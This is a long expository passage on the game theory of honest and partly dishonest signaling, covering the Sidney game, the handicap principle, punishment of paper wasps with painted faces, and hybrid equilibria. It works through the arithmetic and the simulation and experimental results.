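The quantity c + kd is the full price of the food to the child, made up of the signal and the child's share in the parent's loss. Signaling is honest when this price is worth paying for a needy child and not for a healthy one:

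a ≥ c + kd ≥ b

The parent must also want to feed only needy children. Feeding a child costs the parent d and benefits the parent by k times what the child would lose unfed, so this requires a ≥ d/k ≥ b.

If a = 0.9, b = 0.4, d = 0.3 and k = 0.5, then d/k is 0.6 and the parent's condition holds. The child's share in the parent's loss, kd, is 0.15, so the signal must cost between 0.25 and 0.75. The table gives the child's payoffs when c is 0.3.

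| | Signals and gets the food | Stays silent and goes without |
|---|---|---|
| **Needy child** | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| **Healthy child** | 1.05 | 1.10 |

If a signal's cost is above 0.75, even a needy child would stay silent. If it is below 0.25, healthy children would signal too, although signals can still carry some information, as the next section explains.

### Honesty at too high a price

The lowest cost that keeps signals honest is b − kd, which is what a healthy child would gain by lying. Bergstrom and Lachmann noticed that this cost doesn't depend on how many children are healthy. If only one child in a hundred were healthy, each of the other 99 would still have to incur a signaling cost of 0.25 to distinguish itself from the healthy one, even though the parent would lose almost nothing by feeding every child.

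Honest signaling can therefore leave both parties worse off than silence. In the example, a parent who gets no signals does best to feed every child if more than 40% are needy. Suppose half are needy and the signal costs 0.25. The average payoffs are then:

| | Honest signaling | No signals, parent always gives |
|---|---|---|
| **Child** | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| **Parent** | 1.19 | 1.20 |

Parent and child can both do worse with signals than without, but neither can escape alone. A parent who expects signals takes silence to mean that the child is healthy, so a needy child who stops signaling goes hungry. Bergstrom and Lachmann found the same problem in Rufus Johnstone and Grafen's 1992 version of the game, in which the child's need and the parent's condition both vary continuously. If every level of need and condition is equally likely and relatedness is ½, the child averages 1.08 with signals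 and 1.11 without, and the parent averages 1.26 with signals and 1.28 without. Selection may not often lead to honest signaling anyway, as Kane and Zollman found in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (2015).

Signals between relatives can sometimes stay honest without a cost. If b is below kd, a healthy child that took the food would lose more through its parent's loss than it gained, so a cost-free signal is honest. But the parent feeds needy children only if a is at least d/k, and the two conditions together require a to be at least 1/k² times b. For parent and child, where k is 1/2, the needy must stand to lose at least four times as much as the healthy, but in the example they lose only 2.25 times as much. This fits the argument in *The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives* that such signals are likely to be stable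 only when need varies very widely.

### What a liar would pay

In the Sidney game, a needy child and a healthy one pay the same c, so whatever deters liars also burdens honest senders. Suppose instead that the signal costs a needy child cₙ and a healthy child cₕ. The two conditions for honesty then separate:

cₙ ≤ a − kd and cₕ ≥ b − kd

With the numbers above, a healthy child must face a cost of at least 0.25, while a needy one can face any cost up to 0.75, including none. Peter Hurd and Szabolcs Számadó had worked this out in the 1990s for games with a few distinct signals, but biologists still thought that signals that vary continuously in strength had to be costly.

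Lachmann and colleagues showed that they don't. Their simplest example is a cost that falls only on false signals. If a sender of quality q signals at strength s, the cost is

D(q, s) = 0 if s ≤ q

D(q, s) = ∞ if s > q

If a signal costs nothing up to the sender's true quality and the cost jumps beyond that point, every sender signals honestly at no cost. A smooth rise in cost can have nearly the same effect. At an honest equilibrium, exaggerating slightly must cost the sender as much as it gains. This determines how steeply the cost rises at the true value, but not how high the cost is there. Honest signals can therefore cost almost nothing if the curve stays nearly flat up to the true value and then bends sharply upward. Lachmann and colleagues constructed smooth curves of this kind that kept the cost to honest senders below 0.01 in Grafen's game and below 0.001 in Charles Godfray's well-known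 model of begging chicks.

Grafen and Godfray found substantial costs because of the shape they assumed for the cost curve. Grafen's formula qˢ makes the cost rise gradually for every male. Godfray assumed that begging costs a chick the same whether it is hungry or full. Lachmann and colleagues think Godfray's assumption is reasonable if the main danger of begging is attracting predators, in which case honest begging will be costly.

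The shape of the curve also explains why exaggeration persists in Kartik's model. The penalty grows with the square of the lie, so a very small lie incurs almost no penalty. Suppose the penalty were instead proportional to the lie. If receivers took claims at face value, a job applicant with a bias of 0.12 would gain from a small exaggeration at a rate of 2 × 0.12 = 0.24. A penalty of at least 0.24 per unit of exaggeration would therefore stop applicants from exaggerating, so none would incur it.

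### Paper wasps with painted faces

Costs with a sharp bend are easiest to find where receivers impose them. A male sparrow's black bib indicates how well he fights. A large bib takes little effort to grow, but other sparrows attack males whose bibs exaggerate their strength. Lachmann and colleagues attribute the contrast with peacocks to what receivers can check. A sparrow can test a rival by starting a fight, but a peahen learns about a male's genes only through her offspring, when it is too late to punish him.

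The best experimental evidence comes from the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*. Queens' black facial markings vary in how broken up they are. According to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, queens with more broken markings tend to be larger and to rank higher in the colony. Such markings probably take very few resources to produce, which raises the question of why weak wasps don't have them too.

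Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, altered wasps' markings and behavior separately. They painted some queens to look like the top quarter of the population, and gave the rest the same paint without changing their pattern. They also gave some queens a hormone mimic that makes them more dominant, and gave the others only the solvent. This produced four groups of about 20 queens. Each queen then spent two hours with an untreated stranger of similar size, and an observer who didn't know the treatments counted the mounts, bites and grapples on video.

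| | Behavior unchanged | Made more dominant |
|---|---|---|
| **Markings unchanged** | Little aggression, stable ranks | Little aggression, but ranks often unsettled |
| **Painted to look stronger** | More aggression, ranks more often reversed | Little aggression, stable ranks |

Only the wasps that looked strong but didn't act strong drew extra aggression. Wasps that both looked and acted strong did as well as wasps with unaltered markings, so rivals were reacting to the mismatch between appearance and behavior rather than to the paint or the markings themselves.

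The result also suggests an answer to the old objection that punishing a cheat takes effort and seems to benefit everyone except the punisher. Tibbetts and Izzo argue that the punisher is pursuing its own interests. A wasp that meets an opponent whose face signals strength but who behaves weakly may be able to outrank it, so it benefits from continuing to fight.

The study counted aggressive acts, not survival or offspring, so it doesn't establish that faking a badge harms a wasp more than it helps. A cheat could benefit in brief contests over things of little value, where wasps go by the badge without testing it. The result also may not hold everywhere, because all the wasps came from around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the signal varies from place to place, according to *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* (Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues, 2011).

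If receivers who punish dishonesty sometimes misread a signal, they punish honest senders too, so honesty also has a cost. But senders can't control the costs that receivers impose, which makes these costs harder to escape than the cost of producing a signal. Selection constantly favors senders who find a less costly way to produce a costly signal, which can eventually make the signal uninformative.

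Receivers can also respond to whole messages, which Lachmann and colleagues consider essential for language. They imagine someone asking a relative for food with six words, "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". If each word had its own cost, "two" would have to be costly enough to stop a person who needs one goat from asking for two. Asking for two apples would then never be worthwhile. Listeners who penalize false requests avoid this problem because the penalty depends on the complete sentence. They can also consider who gains from a false statement. A buyer whose car does 20 miles per gallon will be angry with a dealer who promised 30, but not with one who promised 10, though both statements are equally false.

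### Four ways to deter a false signal

Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple*, separate the mechanisms that people tend to group together as costly signaling.

| Mechanism | What stops a false signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Differential costs** | The signal costs a false sender more than a true one | Diplomas in Spence's model, ornaments in Grafen's |
| **Differential benefits** | The receiver's response is worth less to a false sender | Begging in Godfray's model |
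| **Punishment** | Receivers impose a cost on senders they find out | Facial markings of paper wasps |
| **Unfakable signals** | A false sender cannot produce the signal | An intricate dance as a signal of agility |

The Sidney game belongs in the second row because both kinds of child have the same signaling cost c, and only the value of the food differs. Biologists treat the game as a standard illustration of the handicap principle, but Chisausky and colleagues reserve the word "handicap" for differential costs.

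The mechanisms can also combine. A starving chick may find begging more exhausting than a well-fed one, yet beg harder because food is worth much more to it. Chisausky and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that honest signaling requires the senders whom receivers want to reward to get more benefit per unit of cost. In their account, it is enough that the signal that best balances a sender's own costs and benefits differs with the sender's quality.

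Definitions of costly signaling conflict most over punishment. Two influential books on animal signals, one by Maynard Smith and David Harper and the other by William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, exclude it, partly because honest senders aren't punished. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, replies that this mistakes one version of the theory for the whole theory. Chisausky and colleagues agree with Fraser in substance, and count punishment as one possible source of differential costs. They add that receivers can punish a sender by ignoring its later signals, which requires the two to meet again.

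A more substantial question is whether signals that can't be faked, called indices, are a distinct kind. In a common example, a spider signals its weight by shaking a rival's web. Heavier spiders shake the web harder, so a light spider can't pass as a heavy one. Another example is the red deer's roar. A deeper roar comes from a longer neck, stags with longer necks are usually larger, and larger stags usually fight better.

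Huttegger, Bruner and Zollman, in *The handicap principle is an artifact*, argue that the division between indices and fakable signals is a product of the models biologists happened to use. Chisausky and colleagues come close to this view. A stag could grow a longer neck without becoming a better fighter, and probably doesn't because such a neck would cause it too much trouble in other ways. If so, the roar is honest for the same reason Spence's diploma is. Chisausky and colleagues accept a signal as unfakable only if it directly displays the quality the receiver cares about. A dance that takes great agility can't be faked by a clumsy bird, but an agile bird with poor eyesight could still use it to misrepresent its skill at finding food.

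The distinction has practical consequences even if it is a matter of degree. A signal that nobody can fake stays honest however much a sender would gain from faking it, but one that can be faked with enough effort or resources becomes unreliable once the gain outweighs them, or once someone finds an easier method.

### Trade-offs instead of costs

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, set out to find every cost function that keeps signals honest. In their model, a sender of quality q asks for an amount z of some resource, and the receiver would like to give it ẑ. Let B be the sender's benefit from the resource. Honesty requires a function T which, when added to B, makes ẑ the sender's best request as well. The general solution is

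T(q, z) = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The term with B′ cancels what the sender would gain by asking for slightly more. The next term, with ε above zero, makes the honest request a maximum of the sender's payoff rather than a minimum. D(q) is the cost or benefit of an honest signal to its sender, and it can take any value. If it is positive, the sender benefits from the signal itself, whatever the receiver does. Számadó and colleagues conclude that the cost of an honest signal does not affect whether honesty is stable, and that biologists should abandon the handicap principle.

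The job applicant with a bias of 0.12 gives a simple case. Here z is the level of job the applicant asks for, and ẑ is the applicant's ability t. The benefit is −(z − t − 0.12)², so B′ at the honest point is 0.24 and B″ is −2. Choosing ε = 1 removes the squared term and leaves

T = D − 0.24(z − t)

The applicant's total payoff is then D − 0.0144 − (z − t)², which is highest when z equals t, for any value of D.

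The calculation is right, but it makes free honesty look more surprising than it is. In this example, D is the same whichever job the applicant asks for, so it can't affect the choice. It works like a fixed fee or gift for applicants of a given ability, and whether it counts as a cost of the signal is partly a matter of accounting convention. Lachmann and colleagues set a harder test by measuring cost against a reference signal that is free for everyone, and honest signals could still be almost free. The conditions on B′ and B″ rule out only small lies. Whether a large lie benefits the applicant depends on the rest of the function.

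Számadó, Samu and Takács had already tested the theory on 196 students in Budapest between January 2018 and January 2019. In each round, a sender of high or low quality chose between two symbols, and a receiver decided whether to give up a resource. Senders earned 1,200 Hungarian forints if they got the resource. Receivers earned 1,200 for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. Players changed roles between rounds and learned the sender's quality after each round. Each of the 12 sessions covered three of the nine treatments, with 20 rounds of each.

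The treatments varied how much high-quality senders paid for the "high" symbol (100 forints, nothing, or −100, meaning they received 100) and how much more the high symbol cost than the low one. In the table, a signal counts as honest if it matches the sender's quality, and a response counts as trusting if the receiver gave after the high symbol or refused after the low one.

| Extra cost of the high symbol | Honest signals | Trusting responses | Correct decisions |
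|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 49.1% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| **1,500 for all senders** | 55.9% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| **1,500 for low quality, 200 for high** | 71.0% | 66.4% | 58.1% |

Receivers did better than chance only in the last row, as the theory predicts. There, a low-quality sender would have to spend 1,500 to gain 1,200, while a high-quality sender spends 200. By contrast, the amount that high-quality senders paid for the high symbol made no significant difference to honesty, which was 59.4% when they received 100, 57.0% when the symbol was free and 60.3% when they paid 100.

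This is good evidence that a cost that is the same for everyone doesn't produce honesty, but weaker evidence that honest signals can be free. The experimenters changed the price of the high symbol by only 200 forints in total, but changed the extra cost to low-quality senders by 1,500, so the price should be expected to have a smaller effect. Also, in the treatment where high-quality senders received 100 forints for the high symbol, they would have received 300 for the low one, so they still gave up 200 to signal honestly, as they did in every treatment in the last row.

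Honesty was also incomplete. By the final rounds of those treatments, more than 90% of low-quality senders used the low symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used the high one. Számadó, Samu and Takács suggest that 20 rounds may have been too few to learn the game. They also note that some high-quality senders chose the high symbol even when its extra cost exceeded the prize, perhaps because players who took every role wanted the signals to work, or because people tend to tell the truth.

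### What is left of the handicap

Chisausky and colleagues accept the mathematics behind these criticisms but worry that readers will take it to refute more than it does. They distinguish the handicap principle, which covers all honest signals between parties in conflict, from the handicap hypothesis, which says that differential costs keep some signals honest and that honest senders bear part of those costs. The principle is false, but the hypothesis describes a possible equilibrium, of which Grafen's model is an example. In their view, cost-free and costly signals lie on a single scale, and the shape of the cost curve determines where a signal falls on it.

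They also narrow the gap between the two camps by pointing out that if the cost curve is smooth and a sender would benefit from a stronger response, the sender's cost must be rising at equilibrium. The sender could then reduce that cost by signaling a little less. Honest senders therefore always signal somewhat more strongly than they would if nobody were watching. For example, the tail streamers of barn swallows, which females use in choosing mates, are longer than is best for flying. This extra cost can be tiny and can coexist with a positive D, but it disappears completely only if the curve has a kink.

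The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call the theory and which cases are common. Számadó and co-authors have since proposed "signalling trade-off theory" as a replacement that also covers dishonest signals. Chisausky and colleagues would rather keep the handicap as one mechanism among several and find out where it operates.

Measuring the costs to honest senders will not show which costs keep signals honest. Számadó, Samu and Takács cite two studies which found that a peacock's train hardly hampers its movement, and they count this against the handicap principle. The finding does count against the claim that honest signals must be a heavy burden. But a train that hardly burdens a strong peacock might still be a severe burden for a weak one, and only the cost to the weak one matters for honesty. To measure that cost, researchers have to give animals signals that they would not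 have produced themselves, as Tibbetts and Izzo did with paint.

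## Equilibria in which some signals are lies

Begging in the Sidney game is honest only if it costs at least b − kd, or 0.25 with the previous section's values (a = 0.9, b = 0.4, d = 0.3 and k = 0.5). Suppose begging costs only 0.05 and 20% of children are needy. Healthy children would gain by begging, so full honesty is not an equilibrium.

In one equilibrium, every needy child begs, some healthy children beg too, and parents feed some of the children who beg. Economists call this a hybrid equilibrium. In another equilibrium, children don't beg and parents don't respond to begging.

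### Liars and doubters

Two strategies for each player are enough to show how such an equilibrium arises. The child can signal only when needy or signal all the time. The parent can give food whenever it gets a signal or never give food. Each cell below gives the child's average payoff, then the parent's.

| | Parent gives after a signal | Parent never gives |
|---|---|---|
| **Child signals only when needy** | 1.14, 1.275 | 0.99, 1.245 |
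| **Child always signals** | 1.30, 1.175 | 0.95, 1.225 |

In every cell, either the child or the parent would do better by switching, so the best replies go round in a circle:

1. If children signal only when needy, parents should respond. Feeding a needy child costs the parent 0.3 and is worth 0.45 to it.
2. If parents respond, healthy children should signal too, because they pay 0.05 and gain 0.25.
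3. If all children signal, parents should stop giving. Feeding a random child still costs 0.3 but is worth only 0.25 on average.
4. If parents never give, every signal is wasted. Children who signal only when needy waste less than those who always signal, so they become more common, and parents again have a reason to respond.

Kane and Zollman compare this to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. The comparison leaves out children that never signal. In step 4, such a child would average 1.00, slightly better than either type in the table. If silent children took over at that point, the chase would end and the population would stay silent.

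### Where the chase balances

The hybrid equilibrium is the mixture at which neither liars nor doubters have an advantage. Let q be the share of signals that parents respond to. A healthy child that signals gains b − kd if its parent responds, and pays c either way. Signaling and silence are equally good for it when

q(b − kd) = c, or q = c / (b − kd)

In the example, q is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, so parents respond to one signal in five. A needy child gains more from the food (a − kd = 0.75). Signaling therefore brings it an average net benefit of 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.10, so every needy child signals.

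Now let x be the probability that a child who signals is needy. Giving and withholding are equally good for the parent when the cost, d, equals k times the child's expected loss:

d = k[xa + (1 − x)b], or x = (d − kb) / (k(a − b))

This gives x = 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4, so 60% of signals are false. To find how many healthy children must be signaling, let n be their share and m the probability of need:

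x = m / (m + (1 − m)n), or n = m(1 − x) / ((1 − m)x)

With m = 0.2, n is 0.375. Among 1,000 children, all 200 needy ones beg, and so do 300 of the 800 healthy ones. Parents respond to 100 of the 500 signals, feeding 40 needy children and 60 healthy ones. The other 160 needy children go hungry.

The same arithmetic fits either a population in which 37.5% of children beg whatever their condition and the rest are always honest, or one in which every healthy child begs 37.5% of the time. Harrington, Ozisik and Pollack describe the equilibrium in the first way in *The Effects of Finite Populations and Selection on the Emergence of Signaling*.

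The signals still carry 0.24 bits of information about the child's condition, compared with 0.72 bits under full honesty. Silence is completely reliable because only healthy children are silent. But the false signals mislead even parents who know exactly how children behave. When a healthy child signals, the parent's probability that the child is healthy falls from 0.8 to 0.6. With only two states, this is a loss of accuracy under the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores.

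The benefits are very uneven. Healthy children gain a lot when a lie works, but on average these gains only offset the payoff they lose by begging. Needy children average 0.70, compared with 0.60 in a silent population where parents never give. Parents do no better by responding to signals than by ignoring them, and they average slightly less than in the silent population (1.2375 instead of 1.25) because they share in their children's losses from begging.

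### Raising the cost buys trust, not honesty

The signal's cost, c, appears in the formula for q but not in the formulas for x or n. So as long as c is too low for full honesty, raising it makes parents respond more often but doesn't change the rate of lying.

When the cost rises from 0.05 to 0.10, parents at first still respond to 20% of signals, so healthy children now lose more by begging than they gain on average, and some stop. Signals become more reliable, so parents respond to more of them. Lying then becomes worthwhile again, and healthy children resume begging until the population reaches a new equilibrium. There, 37.5% of healthy children beg, as before, but parents respond to 40% of signals.

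| Cost of the signal | Signals parents respond to | Healthy children who signal | Signals that are false | Information in parents' acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 20% | 37.5% | 60% | 0.02 bits |
| **0.10** | 40% | 37.5% | 60% | 0.04 bits |
| **0.20** | 80% | 37.5% | 60% | 0.12 bits |
| **0.30** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.72 bits |

The last row is the honest equilibrium. Just below a cost of 0.25, parents respond to nearly every signal even though most are false. Above 0.25, parents can't respond any more often to offset the higher cost, so lying stops. A researcher who measured lying at several costs below the threshold could easily conclude that cost doesn't affect honesty.

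Needy children benefit from a higher signal cost even though they bear it every time. At a cost of 0.20, signaling is worth 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.40 to them on average, four times as much as at a cost of 0.05.

What does change the rate of lying is how much the receiver stands to lose. If giving food cost the parent 0.4 instead of 0.3, a signal would have to be true 80% of the time before responding was worthwhile. Only 6.25% of healthy children would then signal, and 20% of signals would be false. (The response rate would change too, from 20% to 25%, because a child shares in its parent's loss and so has less to gain from the food.)

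The base rate of need affects how often healthy children signal. If 10% of children were needy instead of 20%, about 17% of healthy children would signal. At 30%, about 64% would. Healthy children lie more when need is common because there are more true signals to hide among. The share of signals that are false stays at 60% in each case because that is where parents are indifferent.

Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* finds the same pattern in a simplified version of Spence's job market. Employers either trust diplomas, paying 2 to workers who have one and 1 to those who don't, or ignore them and pay everyone the average wage. Suppose half of workers are highly productive and a diploma requires 0.6 units of education, which is too little to deter less productive workers. At the hybrid equilibrium, 60% of employers trust diplomas and half of the less productive workers have one. Raising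 the requirement to 0.8 increases the share of trusting employers to 80%, but half of the less productive workers still get a diploma.

This result depends on restricting employers to two responses. If employers instead pay diploma holders their average worth, the wage is 1 + p, where p is the share of diploma holders who are highly productive. A less productive worker without a diploma earns 1, so the extra wage just covers the cost of a diploma when p equals the education requirement. At a requirement of 0.6, two thirds of the less productive workers get diplomas, and at 0.8 only a quarter do. A higher cost now reduces lying because employers can adjust the wage gradually as their confidence in diplomas changes.

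So the claim that cost leaves lying unchanged holds for receivers who face an all-or-nothing choice, such as a parent with one indivisible piece of food or an overseer who must either approve or reject an AI system's work. It doesn't apply to a receiver who can adjust its response by degrees.

### Receivers who would respond anyway

The hybrid equilibrium also requires that a parent with no information prefers to keep the food:

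d > k[ma + (1 − m)b]

In the example, this holds as long as fewer than 40% of children are needy. If half are needy, the chase stops at step 3. When signals are uninformative, parents then do better to feed every child than to feed none, so liars keep getting fed and lying does not decline.

Two outcomes are then possible when signaling does the child little harm. In one, nobody signals and parents always give, which earns the child 1.35 and the parent 1.20. In the other, every child signals, and parents give to those who do but would refuse a silent child. No child stops signaling because it would be refused, so everyone loses a little to a signal that carries no information. The child averages 1.30 and the parent 1.175. This second outcome is less secure, because no child is ever silent and so parents lose nothing by becoming willing to feed silent children.

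In 1993, Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen published a version of the Sidney game in which most signalers are honest and a small minority cheat. Biologists often cited it as evidence that signals need only be honest on average. *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling*, a 2009 article, searched the same game with genetic algorithms, which imitate selection and mutation in a computer. It describes another equilibrium, in which nobody signals and every donor gives. Players earn more at this equilibrium than at the one with a few cheats, and random populations were far more likely to reach it.

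Learning can lead to the same outcome. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, computer agents played the Sidney game and adjusted their behavior by trial and error. Within a certain range of payoffs, most learned to give the resource without waiting for a signal, though the majority shrank as the payoffs approached the edge of that range. So a model in which some signals are lies can have an equilibrium that works better because no one signals.

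Quanta Magazine (2013) reported that Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger's 2013 model of partially honest communication explains how signaling could evolve and solves Bergstrom and Lachmann's problem of honest signals that leave both parties worse off than silence. That solution needs qualifying in the Sidney game. If parents would otherwise give nothing, honest signaling never leaves the child worse off than silence, because a needy child signals only when the food benefits it at least as much as the signal harms it. Both parties can lose only when parents would otherwise feed every child, and in that case no hybrid equilibrium of this kind exists to replace honest signaling.

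### Which outcome evolves

Biologists had mostly looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning strategies that a small number of mutants can't invade. Honest begging is evolutionarily stable if begging reduces a child's fitness enough. The hybrid isn't, because a healthy child that begs a little more or less often than the others does just as well as they do.

Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, argue that the test shows that an honest population would stay honest, but not that a population is likely to become honest in the first place. In a 2010 study, they applied the replicator dynamics to the Sidney game and found that, where interests conflict, populations were more likely to end up without communication than with honest signals. In some cases, fewer than 20% of random starting populations became honest. Populations could fail to communicate even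 when parent and child were clones with no conflict of interest, especially if need was very common or very rare. Huttegger and Zollman doubt that cost can explain honest signals if the same cost makes them unlikely to evolve.

The signal's cost makes it harder for signaling to begin. Suppose that nobody signals and most parents never give. A needy child that begins to signal gains a − kd if its parent responds and loses c either way, so it benefits on average only if the fraction of parents who would respond exceeds c / (a − kd). That threshold is 40% for a signal cost of 0.30, which is enough for full honesty, and 6.7% for a cost of 0.05. *CDC (Cindy and David's Conversations) game*, an article that adapts the Sidney game to pandemic policy, lists the same threshold among the conditions for silence to be stable. Since nobody is signaling yet, selection does not affect how parents would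 respond, so chance or the population's starting point determines whether enough of them would.

Kane and Zollman measured how much this matters across the range of possible payoffs. They drew 1,000 random versions of the Sidney game in which honest signaling is an equilibrium and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. After 10,000 generations, hardly any starting points had led to honesty in almost half of the games. Populations reached honesty more often when the signal cost little more than the minimum needed for honesty.

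They then drew 1,000 games in which the signal's cost was too low to sustain honest signaling and a hybrid equilibrium existed. They ran each one for 50,000 generations because populations change slowly near the hybrid. The hybrid typically attracted many more starting populations than honest signaling had in the first set. It attracted the most when the cost was fairly low but not close to zero. As the cost approaches zero, so does the share of signals that parents respond to, and the hybrid becomes hard to distinguish from a population in which parents never give.

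The two sets of games are not quite comparable. In every game in the second set, parents with no information would withhold food, while in some games in the first set they would give it. The first set therefore allowed an alternative to honest signaling, in which parents always give food, that the second set did not.

A further simulation avoids this problem by putting both equilibria in the same game. The child can stay silent or send one of two signals, which reduce its payoff by different amounts. The larger reduction is enough to support full honesty, and the smaller one isn't. Kane and Zollman again drew 1,000 sets of payoffs. In the great majority of these games, more starting populations led to the hybrid equilibrium with the smaller reduction than to honesty with the larger one. Honesty had the advantage only if the larger reduction was barely enough to support it and the smaller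 one was close to zero.

(The second signal also creates a stranger equilibrium, in which needy children alternate between the two signals and healthy children alternate between the cheap signal and silence. It exists only if the two costs are in an exact relation. If the cheap signal costs 0.05 in the running example, the expensive one has to cost exactly 0.65. Kane and Zollman set it aside because a random game has zero probability of meeting such a condition.)

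Wagner ran a similar contest in the job market game, with one diploma that required 1.025 units of education, just enough to support honesty, and an easier one whose requirement varied from 0.2 to 0.9. At every level of the easier requirement, more of the random starting populations evolved to the hybrid equilibrium than to honesty. This held whether players imitated others who were doing well or switched to approximately their best reply. Many populations ended up ignoring diplomas.

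These results are good evidence that partial honesty is easier to reach than full honesty when both are possible. But the simulations start each population once and then let selection run without mutation or random drift, which rules out one route to honesty. At the two-signal hybrid nobody uses the high-cost signal, so selection has no effect on how parents would respond to it. Suppose it costs 0.30 in the running example, and drift leaves more than 53% of parents willing to respond to it. Needy children would then do better by switching to it. Healthy children would do worse by switching, and parents would soon learn that the low-cost signal came only from healthy children. Simulations with drift could show whether this would happen often enough to matter.

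### Circling the equilibrium

Under the replicator dynamics, if a population starts close enough to the hybrid, children who never signal and parents who give without a signal disappear. The proportions of the remaining liars, honest children, doubters and believers then circle the equilibrium indefinitely, much like those of the liars and believers in the games of pure conflict. Over a full cycle, an average of 37.5% of healthy children signal and 20% of parents respond, but at any one moment both shares can be far from these averages.

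UCI Social Sciences' *Hunger game* (2013), a summary of the 2013 article, describes evolving populations as settling into a fixed ratio of honesty to dishonesty. Under these equations, a fixed ratio describes the average better than it describes what populations do.

A small change to the rules can also turn the loops into spirals. When Harrington and colleagues updated populations one whole generation at a time, the populations spiraled outwards, swinging between mostly honest and mostly deceptive signaling. Populations spiral inwards if players switch to their best reply instead of imitating others, and Wagner proved that in the job market game, populations that start near the hybrid converge to it.

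A small, steady rate of mutation also pulls populations inwards, to a stable point close to the hybrid. Kane and Zollman cite later work by Huttegger and Zollman in which hybrid equilibria became more important once mutation was added to the model. Reports near the hybrid are informative, so a population that settles there keeps communicating. In the games of pure conflict, by contrast, mutation drew populations to a point where reports were worthless.

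Random events in finite populations keep the swings going. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2024) simulated individual senders and receivers instead of tracking shares of an infinite population. Where hybrid equilibria existed, populations moved towards them but then swung irregularly, and often drastically, around the predicted values. According to a database summary of the published article (2025), the size of the swings depended on the frequency and size of mutations, and faster evolution on one side could dampen the swings on the other. Signaling was also hard to establish in populations that didn't already signal.

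Harrington and colleagues had also found that honest signaling and the hybrid are hard to reach from silence. They drew a million sets of payoffs for each kind of equilibrium and started with populations in which 97% of children never signaled and 97% of parents never gave. Honest signaling was the hardest outcome to reach, followed by the hybrid. The hybrid is therefore still easier to reach than honesty when populations start from silence, but random starting mixtures make both look easier to reach than they would be for a species that has not yet evolved a signal.

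The cycles of honesty and deception did not appear in Harrington and colleagues' own finite populations of 100 or 1,000 individuals. Their method of selection may explain why this seems to conflict with the later simulations. They chose which individuals reproduced by holding small tournaments, selecting only the best member of each randomly chosen group. They cite earlier work showing that this method can't hold a population at a mixture of strategies, which is what a hybrid equilibrium is.

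### People and animals

In *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle*, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2015) had human subjects play a game of this kind. The signal cost too little to align the interests of sender and receiver, and the theory predicts partly informative signals in that case. The subjects did learn to communicate, and the version published in 2020, *Communication without common interest*, concludes that partial communication can occur even when interests don't coincide.

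The experiment rules out the simple view that communication needs either shared interests or a signal costly enough to replace them. It gives less support to the hybrid equilibrium as the explanation, because limited reasoning and a dislike of lying, the two explanations tested in the cheap-talk experiments, could also produce partly honest signals in this game. Changing the signal's cost would distinguish these explanations. At a hybrid equilibrium, receivers should become more trusting as the cost rises, while senders lie as much as before. If limited reasoning or a dislike of lying explains the honesty, there is no reason to expect that combination.

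The evidence from animals is much thinner. In 2015, Kane and Zollman still considered it an open question whether hybrid equilibria exist in nature. They point to several studies that found little or no cost in signals such as roosters' crowing and nestlings' begging. These findings are a problem for the handicap principle and consistent with a hybrid equilibrium, but they are equally consistent with honest signals that would be costly only to a liar, so we can't use low costs to distinguish between the two.

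A hybrid equilibrium can also look like an honest system with some noise. Kane and Zollman report a suggestion from the 2013 article to reanalyze existing data for variation both in how senders signal and in how receivers respond to the same signal. Based on the model, the direction of the errors may also help distinguish the two. At a hybrid equilibrium, healthy young sometimes beg but needy young always do, and parents sometimes ignore begging but never feed silent young. Ordinary noise should produce errors in both directions.

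The swings that Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton found make a single season's data less useful, since the population might be in a mostly honest phase or a mostly dishonest one. But the three suggest that repeated measurements of the same population could show lying rise and fall, with distrust following, a pattern that an honest system with constant noise would not produce.

How widely the theory applies also depends on whether its two states are realistic. Hunger and quality vary by degrees, and in their review *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky and colleagues consider continuous models a better fit for most biological systems. Kane and Zollman note that all the hybrid equilibria found so far belong to models with a limited number of states, signals and responses. In a continuous model, senders at each level of need would probably have to choose at random from a range of signals, with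 receivers randomizing similarly. Little is known about whether such an equilibrium exists. Kane and Zollman argue, however, that nature is sometimes discrete in the ways that matter, since a female either mates with a male or doesn't.

Models with more than two states have other forms of partial honesty. In a partial pooling equilibrium, children at several neighboring levels of need all send the same signal, like the biased senders who can credibly report only a range. Every child at a given level behaves alike, so the signal is vague instead of false. Számadó's models of animal contests are closer to the hybrid because they have a stable mixture of honest and dishonest threats. If hybrid equilibria don't exist in continuous models, these alternatives could still explain why signals between parties in partial conflict are informative but not fully reliable.

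## Why receivers keep responding to signals that sometimes mislead

At the hybrid equilibrium in the previous section, 60% of begging is false, yet parents still respond to some of it. They can afford to because feeding a needy child benefits a parent more than feeding a healthy one harms it. Any receiver that can either respond to a signal or ignore it faces the same comparison. Let p be the probability that the signal is true, G what the receiver gains by responding to a true signal instead of ignoring it, and L what it loses by responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile when

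pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

The receiver can therefore tolerate up to G/L false signals for every true one. In the begging example, G is 0.15 and L is 0.10, so a parent can tolerate up to 1.5 false signals for every true one, which means up to 60% of the signals can be false.

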